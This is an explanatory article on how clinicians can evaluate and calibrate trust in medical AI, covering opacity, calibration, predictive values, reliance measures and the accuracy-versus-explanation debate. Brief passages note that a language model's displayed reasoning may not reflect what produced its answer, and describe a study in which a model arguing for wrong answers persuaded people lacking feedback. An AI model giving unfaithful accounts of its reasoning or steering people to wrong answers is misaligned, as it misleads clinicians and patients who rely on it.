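# How clinicians should evaluate, supervise and trust medical AI whose reasoning is only partly visible

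## What can a clinician see of how a medical AI reaches its answer?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, or a question about one, and returns a prediction, a label or written advice. Nearly all of it now uses machine learning. Developers run a procedure that adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program's outputs fit a collection of past examples. The result is a model, whose rules the developers did not write themselves. A model can be very accurate even when nobody, including its makers, can say in ordinary terms why it gave a particular answer for a particular patient.

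Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell why a system gave a particular output, and it is seldom total in practice. A product may display a percentage, a coloured overlay on a scan, a list of references or several paragraphs of reasoning. A doctor or nurse has to decide how far this information, together with evidence of how often the system is right, justifies acting on its output. Acting on an output is called reliance, and an observer can record it. Trust is an attitude, and a doctor may rely on a tool without trusting it, for example because many patients are waiting.

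Most US physicians now face that decision at work. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care. By November more than half were using AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, a company that offers AI tools to doctors (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

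Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of 950,000 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. A French-language article for Swiss physicians, *OpenEvidence* (2026), adds that a third of the questions concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the asker's own field. A cardiologist who asks about a rash is less able to check the answer against her own knowledge. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

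### A risk score, an image classifier and a language model

A risk score computed from hospital records takes values such as age, vital signs and laboratory results and returns a number, usually the probability of some event within a stated time. The simplest kind multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. An invented score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might start at −4 and add 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate in the blood, 0.02 for each year of age, and 1 if the heart rate is above 100. A 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate above 100 gets −4 + 2 + 1.4 + 1 = 0.4, which the standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts to a risk of about 60%. With a lactate of 1, the total would be −1.1 and the risk about 25%. Anyone who has the weights can redo this by hand and see how much the lactate mattered.

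Many scores come from models that are harder to read than a formula. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) counts both as black boxes, meaning that people can examine the inputs and outputs but largely can't understand how one leads to the other. At the bedside, the clinician typically sees the score, perhaps a colour band, and the chart that supplied the inputs. The hospital can also log every score, choose the threshold that triggers an alert, and compare past scores with patients' outcomes. The developer usually keeps the weights and the training data.

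An image classifier takes in the pixels of an X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion or a slide of tissue, and returns a label such as "malignant", generally with a number between 0 and 1. The clinician can see more here than with many risk scores, because the whole input is visible and a radiologist can read the same X-ray and form her own opinion. But she can't see why the classifier labelled one lesion malignant and the next one benign. Her hospital can run the classifier on archived images with known diagnoses and count the errors. Even the developer, who can inspect every parameter and every training image, will not find the reason stated anywhere in a network with millions of parameters.

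A language model takes in text, such as a question or a pasted clinical note, and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers get models to do this in medicine. Developers can prompt a model to reason before answering, or train it on worked examples that spell out the steps. Medical experts write the best examples but are expensive, so many teams have a stronger model generate them instead. Developers may then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. AlphaMed, one system in the survey, was trained with simple rule-based rewards on multiple-choice clinical questions and developed step-by-step reasoning without any worked examples. Training therefore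 shapes the steps a clinician reads as well as the answer, and those steps may not reflect what produced the answer.

A clinician using a language model may not see all of its input. The vendor's standing instructions precede the clinician's question, and many products also search a library and add the retrieved passages to the input before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Hospitals can buy a managed version, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes one with a secure workspace and governance and compliance features. The hospital can then control who uses the model and with what data, but the vendor still withholds the weights, the training text and the complete chain of thought.

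### Where the opacity comes from

Opacity has several sources, which call for different remedies. Hatherley and colleagues name intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model. The invented sepsis score can illustrate all three. If the company that sells it keeps the weights confidential, the score is opaque because of secrecy, which a contract or regulation could end. If the company prints the weights in the manual, the score may still be opaque to a nurse who has never seen a logistic formula, and an hour of teaching would help. If the company replaced the formula with a large neural network and published all of its parameters, nobody could follow the computation as a chain of reasons, not even a nurse with a doctorate in statistics.

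A model's complexity can make it opaque in two ways, which Hatherley and colleagues take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell, on inspection, how the training data led to the model's parameters. It arises because learning procedures are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a given input, usually because it has far more parameters than a person can hold in mind.

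A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. A small decision tree is easy to follow for any given patient, though its developers may not know why training set the lactate cut-off at 2.3 rather than 2.1. Inference opacity matters more to a clinician treating a patient, while training opacity matters more to a hospital that has to guess how next year's retrained version will behave.

Zohny, in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, sorts transparency partly by who it is for. Insight into a system's architecture and internal processing serves developers and regulators. Knowing what data the system was trained on, and who is responsible for it in a given workplace, also matters to clinicians and patients. Zohny adds "reasoning transparency", which gives clinicians and patients an account in ordinary language of the steps and considerations behind an output.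 A system can provide this account even if its internal workings stay hidden.

### The partial windows

What reaches the clinician's screen is usually one or more of five things.

What clinicians see most often is a confidence score, such as 0.92 beside the word "malignant". The score indicates how strongly the computation favoured that label. Somebody has to measure the score's calibration, meaning whether labels scored 0.92 are right 92% of the time.

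A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the areas of an image that most influenced the output. It can show that the influential pixels lay in the lung and not in the corner of the film, but not how or why they affected the result. For risk scores, a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the input features. In the invented sepsis score, if the average patient's lactate is 1.5, a lactate of 4 contributes 0.5 × (4 − 1.5) = 1.25 to the total before conversion. For a plain formula like this, the breakdown is exact but adds little to what the weights already show. Heat maps and SHAP are both post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. For a black box, they are the closest a clinician will get to a breakdown, though Hatherley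 and colleagues grant that they only approximate the model's computation.

Some systems display archived images or records similar to the new case, with their confirmed diagnoses. A pathologist can compare the slides directly, which is a familiar way of working. However, similarity is defined by the model's own measure, and two images may score as similar because the same scanner produced them.

Products for clinicians now advertise cited sources more than any other way to see what is behind an answer. In its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI promises that the free version for verified US clinicians gives citations with titles, journals, authors and publication dates, so that the reader can open the source. A clinician can check a reference without knowing anything about neural networks, but the check still takes work. According to *OpenEvidence*, the editorial that accompanied the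 OpenEvidence study warned that a citation does not guarantee that the AI has read the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

A clinician may also be able to read a system's chain of thought. AMIE, a Google research system for clinical conversations, displays its step-by-step analysis and cites published guidelines for its recommendations. For a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour, it cited a specific guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England. Zohny suggests that these citations may deserve more weight than the displayed steps, because the steps can leave out what influenced the answer. The tests of AMIE that Zohny describes used simulated patients.

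### What vendors disclose of the reasoning

AMIE is unusual in how much it displays, and the large commercial models of late 2026 disclose less. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, have no setting that returns the raw chain of thought to customers who build on them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that the readable text is a summary written by a different model, and that on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic gives the prevention of misuse as one reason for summarising. Asking for the reasoning in the answer itself is not a reliable workaround, because several of the models may refuse.

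OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies a summary only if the developer opts in. Google does the same for its Gemini 3 models, calling the summaries "thought summaries".

In each case the product's developer, not the clinician, decides whether the reasoning is displayed. Of two hospital assistants built on the same model, one may show a summary of the reasoning beside every answer and the other may show nothing, perhaps only because a programmer left the default setting unchanged. OpenAI's help page for the clinicians' version describes its citations in some detail but does not list a view of the model's reasoning among the features. A clinician who does see "reasoning" should find out whether it is the model's own chain of reasoning or another model's summary, because a summary may omit steps that were in the original.

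Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software running the company's open-weight models should return the complete chain of thought. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can store and read every step. This removes the secrecy but not the complexity, because the chain is text that the network produced and not a record of the computation inside it.

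### Measuring accuracy from outside

A clinic can also measure how often the system is right without examining its internal workings. For a system that answers yes or no, there are four main measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not. If the system produces a score, somebody must first choose the threshold for flagging a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with the disease but also produces more false alarms.

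Sensitivity and specificity describe the system on people whose condition is already known. The clinician has the opposite problem: the flag is known and the condition is not. To get from one to the other she needs the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease in the group under test:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

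Suppose a specialist clinic and a screening programme each use a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. In the clinic, 20% of patients have the disease, compared with 1% in the screening programme.

| | Specialist clinic (20%) | Screening programme (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Missed | 20 | 1 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 990 |
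| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, about 69% | 9 of 108, about 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 720 of 740, about 97% | 891 of 892, about 99.9% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the screening programme, healthy people so outnumber sick people that a 10% error rate among the healthy produces far more false flags than the nine correct ones. A doctor who treats a flag there as a probable diagnosis will be wrong about eleven times in twelve. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it is 90% in both places. A program that never flagged anyone would score 99% in the screening programme while missing every case. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a statement of which patients it came from. A system's track record is measured evidence of how often it is right, on stated patients and under stated conditions.

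A clinician can trust a system for its accuracy, accepting an answer because the system has a good track record on similar patients. She can also trust an answer for its justification, accepting it because the reasons and evidence offered for it hold up when she checks them. She can do either without knowing how the system works.

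## What does calibrated trust mean, and how is it measured?

Some philosophers object to saying that a clinician trusts a machine at all. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) lists five conditions for A to trust B to do something. A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B fails. A might also feel betrayed by a failure, not just disappointed, and A believes B is motivated by goodwill towards A or a commitment to doing what B ought to do. A patient's trust in her surgeon meets all five conditions, but a clinician's use of a sepsis score meets only the first three, because software has no goodwill and can't be held to account. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan also argues that the "rational" account of trust, on which trusting is just predicting what the other party will do, actually describes reliance.

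Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, replies that this argument applies expectations from human relationships to machines without showing that they belong there. Ferrario prefers an account on which a system is trustworthy with respect to a "contract" (a stated property, such as a level of accuracy) if it can maintain that property in use. *Beyond the algorithm* discusses the view of the philosophers Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. On their view, a machine's obligations come from its function, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill can add to a machine's trustworthiness but is not required. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, experts settled on a more practical definition: to trust a medical AI is to give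 it discretionary power over a particular task.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Ryan grants that confidence, competence and vulnerability all apply to AI, and those are the parts of trust that anyone can measure. But Ryan also has a more substantive worry, that talk of trustworthy machines diverts responsibility from the people who build and use them. For example, a hospital that blames "the AI" for a missed case of sepsis may never ask who chose the alert threshold.

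Whichever side is right, trustworthiness is a separate concept from trust and reliance. It is a property of the system and does not depend on what clinicians think of the system or do with its output.

### Trust as a degree of confidence

A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A clinician's trust in an AI's answer is calibrated when her credence that the answer is right matches the system's chance of being right on that kind of case. With the classifier from the earlier example, her credence that a flag is right should be about 0.69 in the specialist clinic and about 0.08 in the screening programme.

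The definition depends on how finely she sorts her cases. "Flagged patients in this programme" is one kind of case, and "flagged patients over 70 with a blurred image" is another, with its own chance of error. Narrower kinds are more useful to her, but their chance of error is harder to measure because each contains fewer past cases.

Ferrario's own definition concerns a broader credence, that the system as a whole is trustworthy. One of Ferrario's examples shows why a single figure for "trust" can mislead. A physician using software that classifies bone fractures is highly confident that it will keep running, because it has not gone down in months, but has little confidence in its accuracy, because it recently mislabelled several images.

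A credence can also be right by luck. If the doctor in the screening programme picks 0.08 by guessing, her credence matches the true chance but isn't justified. Ferrario therefore adopts a reliabilist definition from the philosopher Weng Hong Tang, on which a credence is justified if and only if the process that produced it tends to produce credences close to the true probabilities. One way to score a single credence c against a true probability r is 1 − (c − r)². A doctor who has read the local test results and gives a flag a credence of 0.10 scores 0.9996. A colleague who takes "90% accurate" at face value and gives it 0.90 scores about 0.33. The average score over many such judgements measures how reliable the process is. Nobody knows r directly, so it has to be estimated from outcomes. Tang's definition, as applied here, concerns the reliability of the clinician's way of assessing the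 system, whereas computational reliabilism, a related view, concerns the reliability of the algorithm.

Using a system is a poor way to calibrate trust in it if the user never learns the outcomes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model set to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that always argued for it persuaded them 67% of the time and the model that never did persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants followed the model that was always wrong at least as readily as the one that was always right. The participants were not clinicians, and the questions were puzzles on which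 people are often unsure, but a doctor who refers patients on and never hears the final diagnosis is also working without feedback.

Clinicians can also read a model's work and form an impression of it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such impressions with benchmark scores. Six language models and eight physicians worked through nine clinical cases by questioning a simulated patient. Another 37 physicians then ranked the analyses and scored them on seven qualities, from the logic of the questioning to the completeness of the treatment plan. The study combined the physicians' scores into a measure of perceived capability. This measure rose with a model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real cases, but more slowly at higher levels of accuracy.

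That is mildly encouraging, but six data points, one per model, are too few to establish the shape of a curve. The physicians also had reference diagnoses on the screen while they scored, so the result doesn't show that they could have spotted a wrong answer unaided. Overall clinical acceptability had the largest effect on their rankings, followed by the logic of the questioning and then diagnostic accuracy. Those are sensible things to value in a colleague, but they mean that judging a model capable is different from being confident that its diagnosis is right.

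### Whether the model's own percentages are accurate

A clinician can use the model's confidence score as her own confidence in an answer only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images. It gives 600 of its labels a confidence of 0.95, and 540 of those (90%) are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.70, and 320 of those (80%) are right. Its average confidence (85%) is close to its overall accuracy (86%) only because overconfidence in the first group nearly cancels out underconfidence in the second. To calculate the expected calibration error, which avoids this cancellation, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences, weighting each by its bin's share of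 the cases. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends partly on how many bins the analyst chooses.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The classifier above scores 0.1235. If its developers corrected the two confidence levels to 0.90 and 0.80, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.118, because even well-calibrated answers at 80% confidence are wrong one time in five. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the calibration error is worth reporting alongside it.

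A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If 10 of the 1,000 people in the screening programme have the disease, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the ten who are ill.

Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Say a skin classifier gives 1,000 labels a confidence of 0.80 and 800 are right. If 900 of the images show lighter skin and 100 darker skin, the result could break down like this:

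| Patients | Labels scored 0.80 | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 747 | 83% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The calibration error for the whole set is zero, but for patients with darker skin, an "80%" on the screen is correct only 53% of the time. Evaluators can detect this only by counting the results for each group separately, and the estimates are imprecise when groups are small. The standard error on the 53% is about 5 percentage points with 100 images and would be about 16 with ten.

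### Why questionnaires about trust are weak evidence

The easiest way to study clinicians' trust in AI is to give them a questionnaire. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, scores on both a 12-item trust questionnaire and its three-item short form shifted when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. But the review adds that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgement. Whether a score of six out of seven is appropriate depends on how trustworthy the system is.

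What people report can also differ from what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, to 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected about a sixth of the right ones. (The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher.) In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed drug doses with various kinds of help. Their reports of how useful the AI's explanations were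 did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

However, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals and found that prior attitudes to AI mostly did predict how often people accepted its advice. No study in the review tested whether those attitudes predicted better decisions. A questionnaire may therefore help a hospital guess whether its staff will use a tool, but the review provides no evidence that it would help predict whether they will use it well.

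### Counting what clinicians do with the advice

Recording how often clinicians follow the AI isn't enough either, because the same rate of agreement can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that is right in two cases out of three and people who follow it in two cases out of three. If they follow it in both cases where it is right and correct it in the third, they are 100% accurate. If they reject it in one of the cases where it is right and follow it in the other two, including the one where it is wrong, they are 33% accurate.

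Agreement may also be a coincidence. A radiologist who had already seen the fracture doesn't rely on the AI when it points to the same fracture. Researchers therefore ask participants for a judgement before and after they see the AI's advice, and compare both judgements with the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, though 20 of the 22 involved lay people or other novices.

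The counts below are for an invented clinician who makes 1,000 yes/no decisions with an AI that is right in 900 of them. The names for the four outcomes where she and the AI initially disagree come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement throughout | 750 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 105 |
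| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | 40 |

Two ratios summarise the disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of her mistakes that she corrected when the AI was right. She corrected 105 of 150, or 70%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct judgements that she kept when the AI was wrong. She kept 40 of 60, or 67%. A clinician who could always tell whether the AI was right would score 100% on both, while one who always deferred to it would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance.

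These ratios leave out the 40 shared errors, in which the AI gave the same wrong answer she had already reached. These errors are no better for the patient, so a hospital interested in outcomes should count all 60 cases in which she ended up with the AI's wrong answer as over-reliance in the broader sense.

Committing to a first answer may make people more or less willing to change their minds, so the results may not carry over to a ward where the AI's answer is already on the screen. The method also needs a correct answer to compare against, and treatment decisions often lack one. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. But their first prescriptions for the same patient had varied widely, and a change of dose is not in itself good or bad. The researchers also looked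 at whether the physicians stopped unsafe suggestions, which is a more informative test.

### Does supervision make the AI more accurate?

Sorting the same 1,000 decisions by whether the AI was right gives a simple formula for a yes/no decision:

final accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·c

Here p is the AI's accuracy, h is the share of its correct advice that the clinician accepts, and c is the share of its wrong advice that she corrects. In the example, p = 0.90. She ended with the right answer in 855 of the 900 cases where the AI was right, so h = 0.95, and in 40 of the 100 where it was wrong, so c = 0.40. Her final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895.

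Before seeing any advice, she was right in 810 cases, or 81%, so the AI helped her a good deal. But the AI alone would have scored 90%. Her supervision made its answers slightly worse, because she corrected 40 errors and introduced 45.

Supervision adds accuracy only when the errors it removes outnumber the errors it introduces:

(1 − p)·c > p·(1 − h)

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors left to catch and more right answers to spoil. If the clinician goes on accepting 95% of right advice, this is the share of wrong advice she must correct just to break even:

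| AI's accuracy (p) | Share of errors she must correct (c) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a clinician who catches 40% of its errors must also accept about 99.6% of its right answers to avoid being less accurate than the AI alone.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used the same formula in an experiment with 240 lay people, who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI was designed to be right 75% of the time. People who saw only its overall verdict accepted 67.8% of its right advice and corrected 43.8% of its wrong advice, for a final accuracy of 61.8%. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. They accepted 77.4% and corrected 35.4%, for a final accuracy of 66.9%. The second group did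 better mostly because they were more willing to agree with the AI, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. Either group would have reached 75% by accepting all of its advice.

A clinician can have calibrated trust and still add nothing to the AI's accuracy. If she knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time, her credence in every answer should be 0.90, and she has no reason to overrule any of them. She would then have h = 1 and c = 0, and match the AI exactly. To do better, she needs to distinguish cases where the AI has a 99% chance of being right from cases where it has a 40% chance. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she should overrule a yes/no answer only when her credence in it falls below 0.5.

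The formula counts every error equally, but errors are seldom equally bad. Suppose that of the 40 errors the clinician corrected, 10 were missed cancers and 30 were false alarms, and that all 45 errors she introduced were biopsies of healthy people. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten unnecessary biopsies, her corrections prevented harm equal to 130 unnecessary biopsies, and her mistakes caused 45. Her supervision did more good than harm, even though it lowered accuracy. If the errors she introduced were the more serious ones, a small gain in accuracy could hide a lot of harm. A clinic should therefore calculate h and c separately for the AI's positive and negative answers, and agree on how bad each kind of error is before looking at the results.

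The formula also treats h and c as fixed. They may change with the AI's accuracy, since a clinician who rarely meets an error may stop looking for one, and they may differ between groups of patients, as calibration does. When there are more than two possible answers, a clinician can reject a wrong one and still not choose the right one. For example, a doctor may rightly reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia but settle on asthma when the patient has a clot in the lung.

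## Is proven accuracy enough, or must the reasons be known?

A track record on similar patients is enough to calibrate a clinician's trust in a system, but whether it also justifies acting on an answer is disputed. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found no consensus and no trend over time. Two philosophers who came up repeatedly were Alex John London, who argues that accuracy matters more than explanation, and Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to medical ethics as a fifth principle alongside autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

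### The case for accuracy

London starts from the fact that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and psychiatrists have used lithium to steady moods for half a century without agreeing on why it helps. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add paracetamol, whose workings researchers are still uncovering. Clinical judgement can be just as opaque. A doctor who lowers a dose because her patient is older and sicker than the people in the trial relies on associations that she has built up over years and may not be able to describe.

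The next premise is that careful testing justifies such treatments, and that a convincing theory cannot replace it. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying more often. About half of the drugs tested in phase III, the large trials that precede approval, fail, although their developers had reasons to expect success.

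The last premise is that opaque AI is not so different from the rest of medicine. Developers of an image classifier do not give it a theory of the disease. It works from associations, and nobody can explain its individual outputs. Much of ordinary practice is similar, so if testing can justify lithium, it can justify an opaque classifier. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes the point with a simpler tool, arguing that we "do not ask how a hammer works" but whether the person using it did a good job.

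This argument applies to medicine, not to every kind of expertise. Structural engineers know nearly everything relevant about loads and materials, so they can calculate in advance whether a bridge will hold, and it is fair to demand their reasons. For fields where knowledge is less complete, London agrees with Aristotle that it is sometimes enough to show that something is so without showing why.

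Preferring an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow, is harder to justify if it is also less accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women in a screening programme have cancer. An opaque classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and an interpretable one 85%, with the same specificity. The interpretable one would miss 15 cancers instead of 10, and anyone who chooses it should be able to say what benefit to patients justifies missing five more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

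London proposes that regulators confine each system to the specific tasks on which it has passed its tests, much as they approve a drug for stated conditions. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

Critics object to comparing medical AI with drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that a drug's effect usually carries over from the trial to other hospitals, whereas a model's accuracy may collapse in another hospital in the same city. For example, a classifier that had beaten specialists during development could not grade many retinal photographs from a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she is weighing, so she would notice if the trials included hardly anyone of her patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same comparison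 for a black box if the developer discloses whose data went into it. But she could not check characteristics that nobody recorded, such as the brightness of the room. Testing can still justify using a model without a known mechanism, as it can for a drug, but the evidence must be more local than it is for a drug.

### Computational reliabilism

A run of successes can be luck. A program that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. If a hundred companies each tested such a program on ten cases, at least one could probably advertise 90% accuracy.

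Computational reliabilism holds that a doctor is justified in believing an AI system's output if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time and not by chance. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed the theory for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medicine. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, regard it as essential for building dependable systems, though they think it doesn't sufficiently address how a system fits into a clinic.

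The theory names four indicators of reliability, which would apply roughly as follows to a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. First, developers verify the program by comparing its doses with known solutions, and validate it by comparing them with measurements from real patients. Second, they vary the inputs and assumptions in a robustness analysis to find out whether the results depend on a quirk of the model. Third, they collect the program's history of use elsewhere, including its failures. Fourth, oncologists and pharmacists judge the program and its results against what they know.

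None of this requires looking inside the program, and Durán and Jongsma doubt that doing so would settle much. If a second program explains the first, somebody has to show that the second one is right, and it is usually opaque too. Durán and Jongsma would still count such explanations as further evidence that the first program is reliable.

They caution that a reliable output justifies a belief but doesn't by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Two doctors could both believe it and put safety first, yet make different decisions. One starts antibiotics immediately because the infection can kill. The other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

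Suppose one doctor judges that treating a healthy baby does 1 unit of harm and failing to treat an infected one does 20. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the risk of infection exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If the other doctor puts the second harm at only 5 units, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. At a predicted risk of 10%, the first doctor should treat and the second should not. Improving the algorithm would not show which doctor's weights are right.

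### An accurate model that was unsafe to use

The best-known test of the accuracy view comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted formula like the invented sepsis score. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still chose logistic regression over the neural networks.

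It did so because of another model, which was less accurate but made of readable rules. One of those rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

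Nobody observed this in the neural network, although Theunissen and Browning, like others, present it as a finding about the network. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the neural networks certainly had too. They knew several ways to repair it, but they were put off by having no way to find out what else needed repair. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy was protective.

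Ordinary accuracy testing would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care, and 20% would die at home. The test records come from the same hospitals as the training records, where these patients go to intensive care, so they also show 5%, and a model that predicts 5% looks accurate. If a hospital then uses the prediction to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 would die instead of 50. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes a model with this pattern as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

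London, whom Theunissen and Browning quote, answers that the model is "actuarially correct". It predicts who will die given the usual care, and the mistake is to use it to predict who would be safe without that care. On this view, clinicians should use a system only for the exact decision on which it has been shown to work. I think that is right but incomplete. To show that a model works for deciding whom to send home, researchers need a trial in which it helps make that decision, and the project was planning one. The researchers first had to judge whether the neural networks were safe enough to try on patients. The networks' accuracy on old records couldn't settle that, but reading a simpler model at least revealed the danger.

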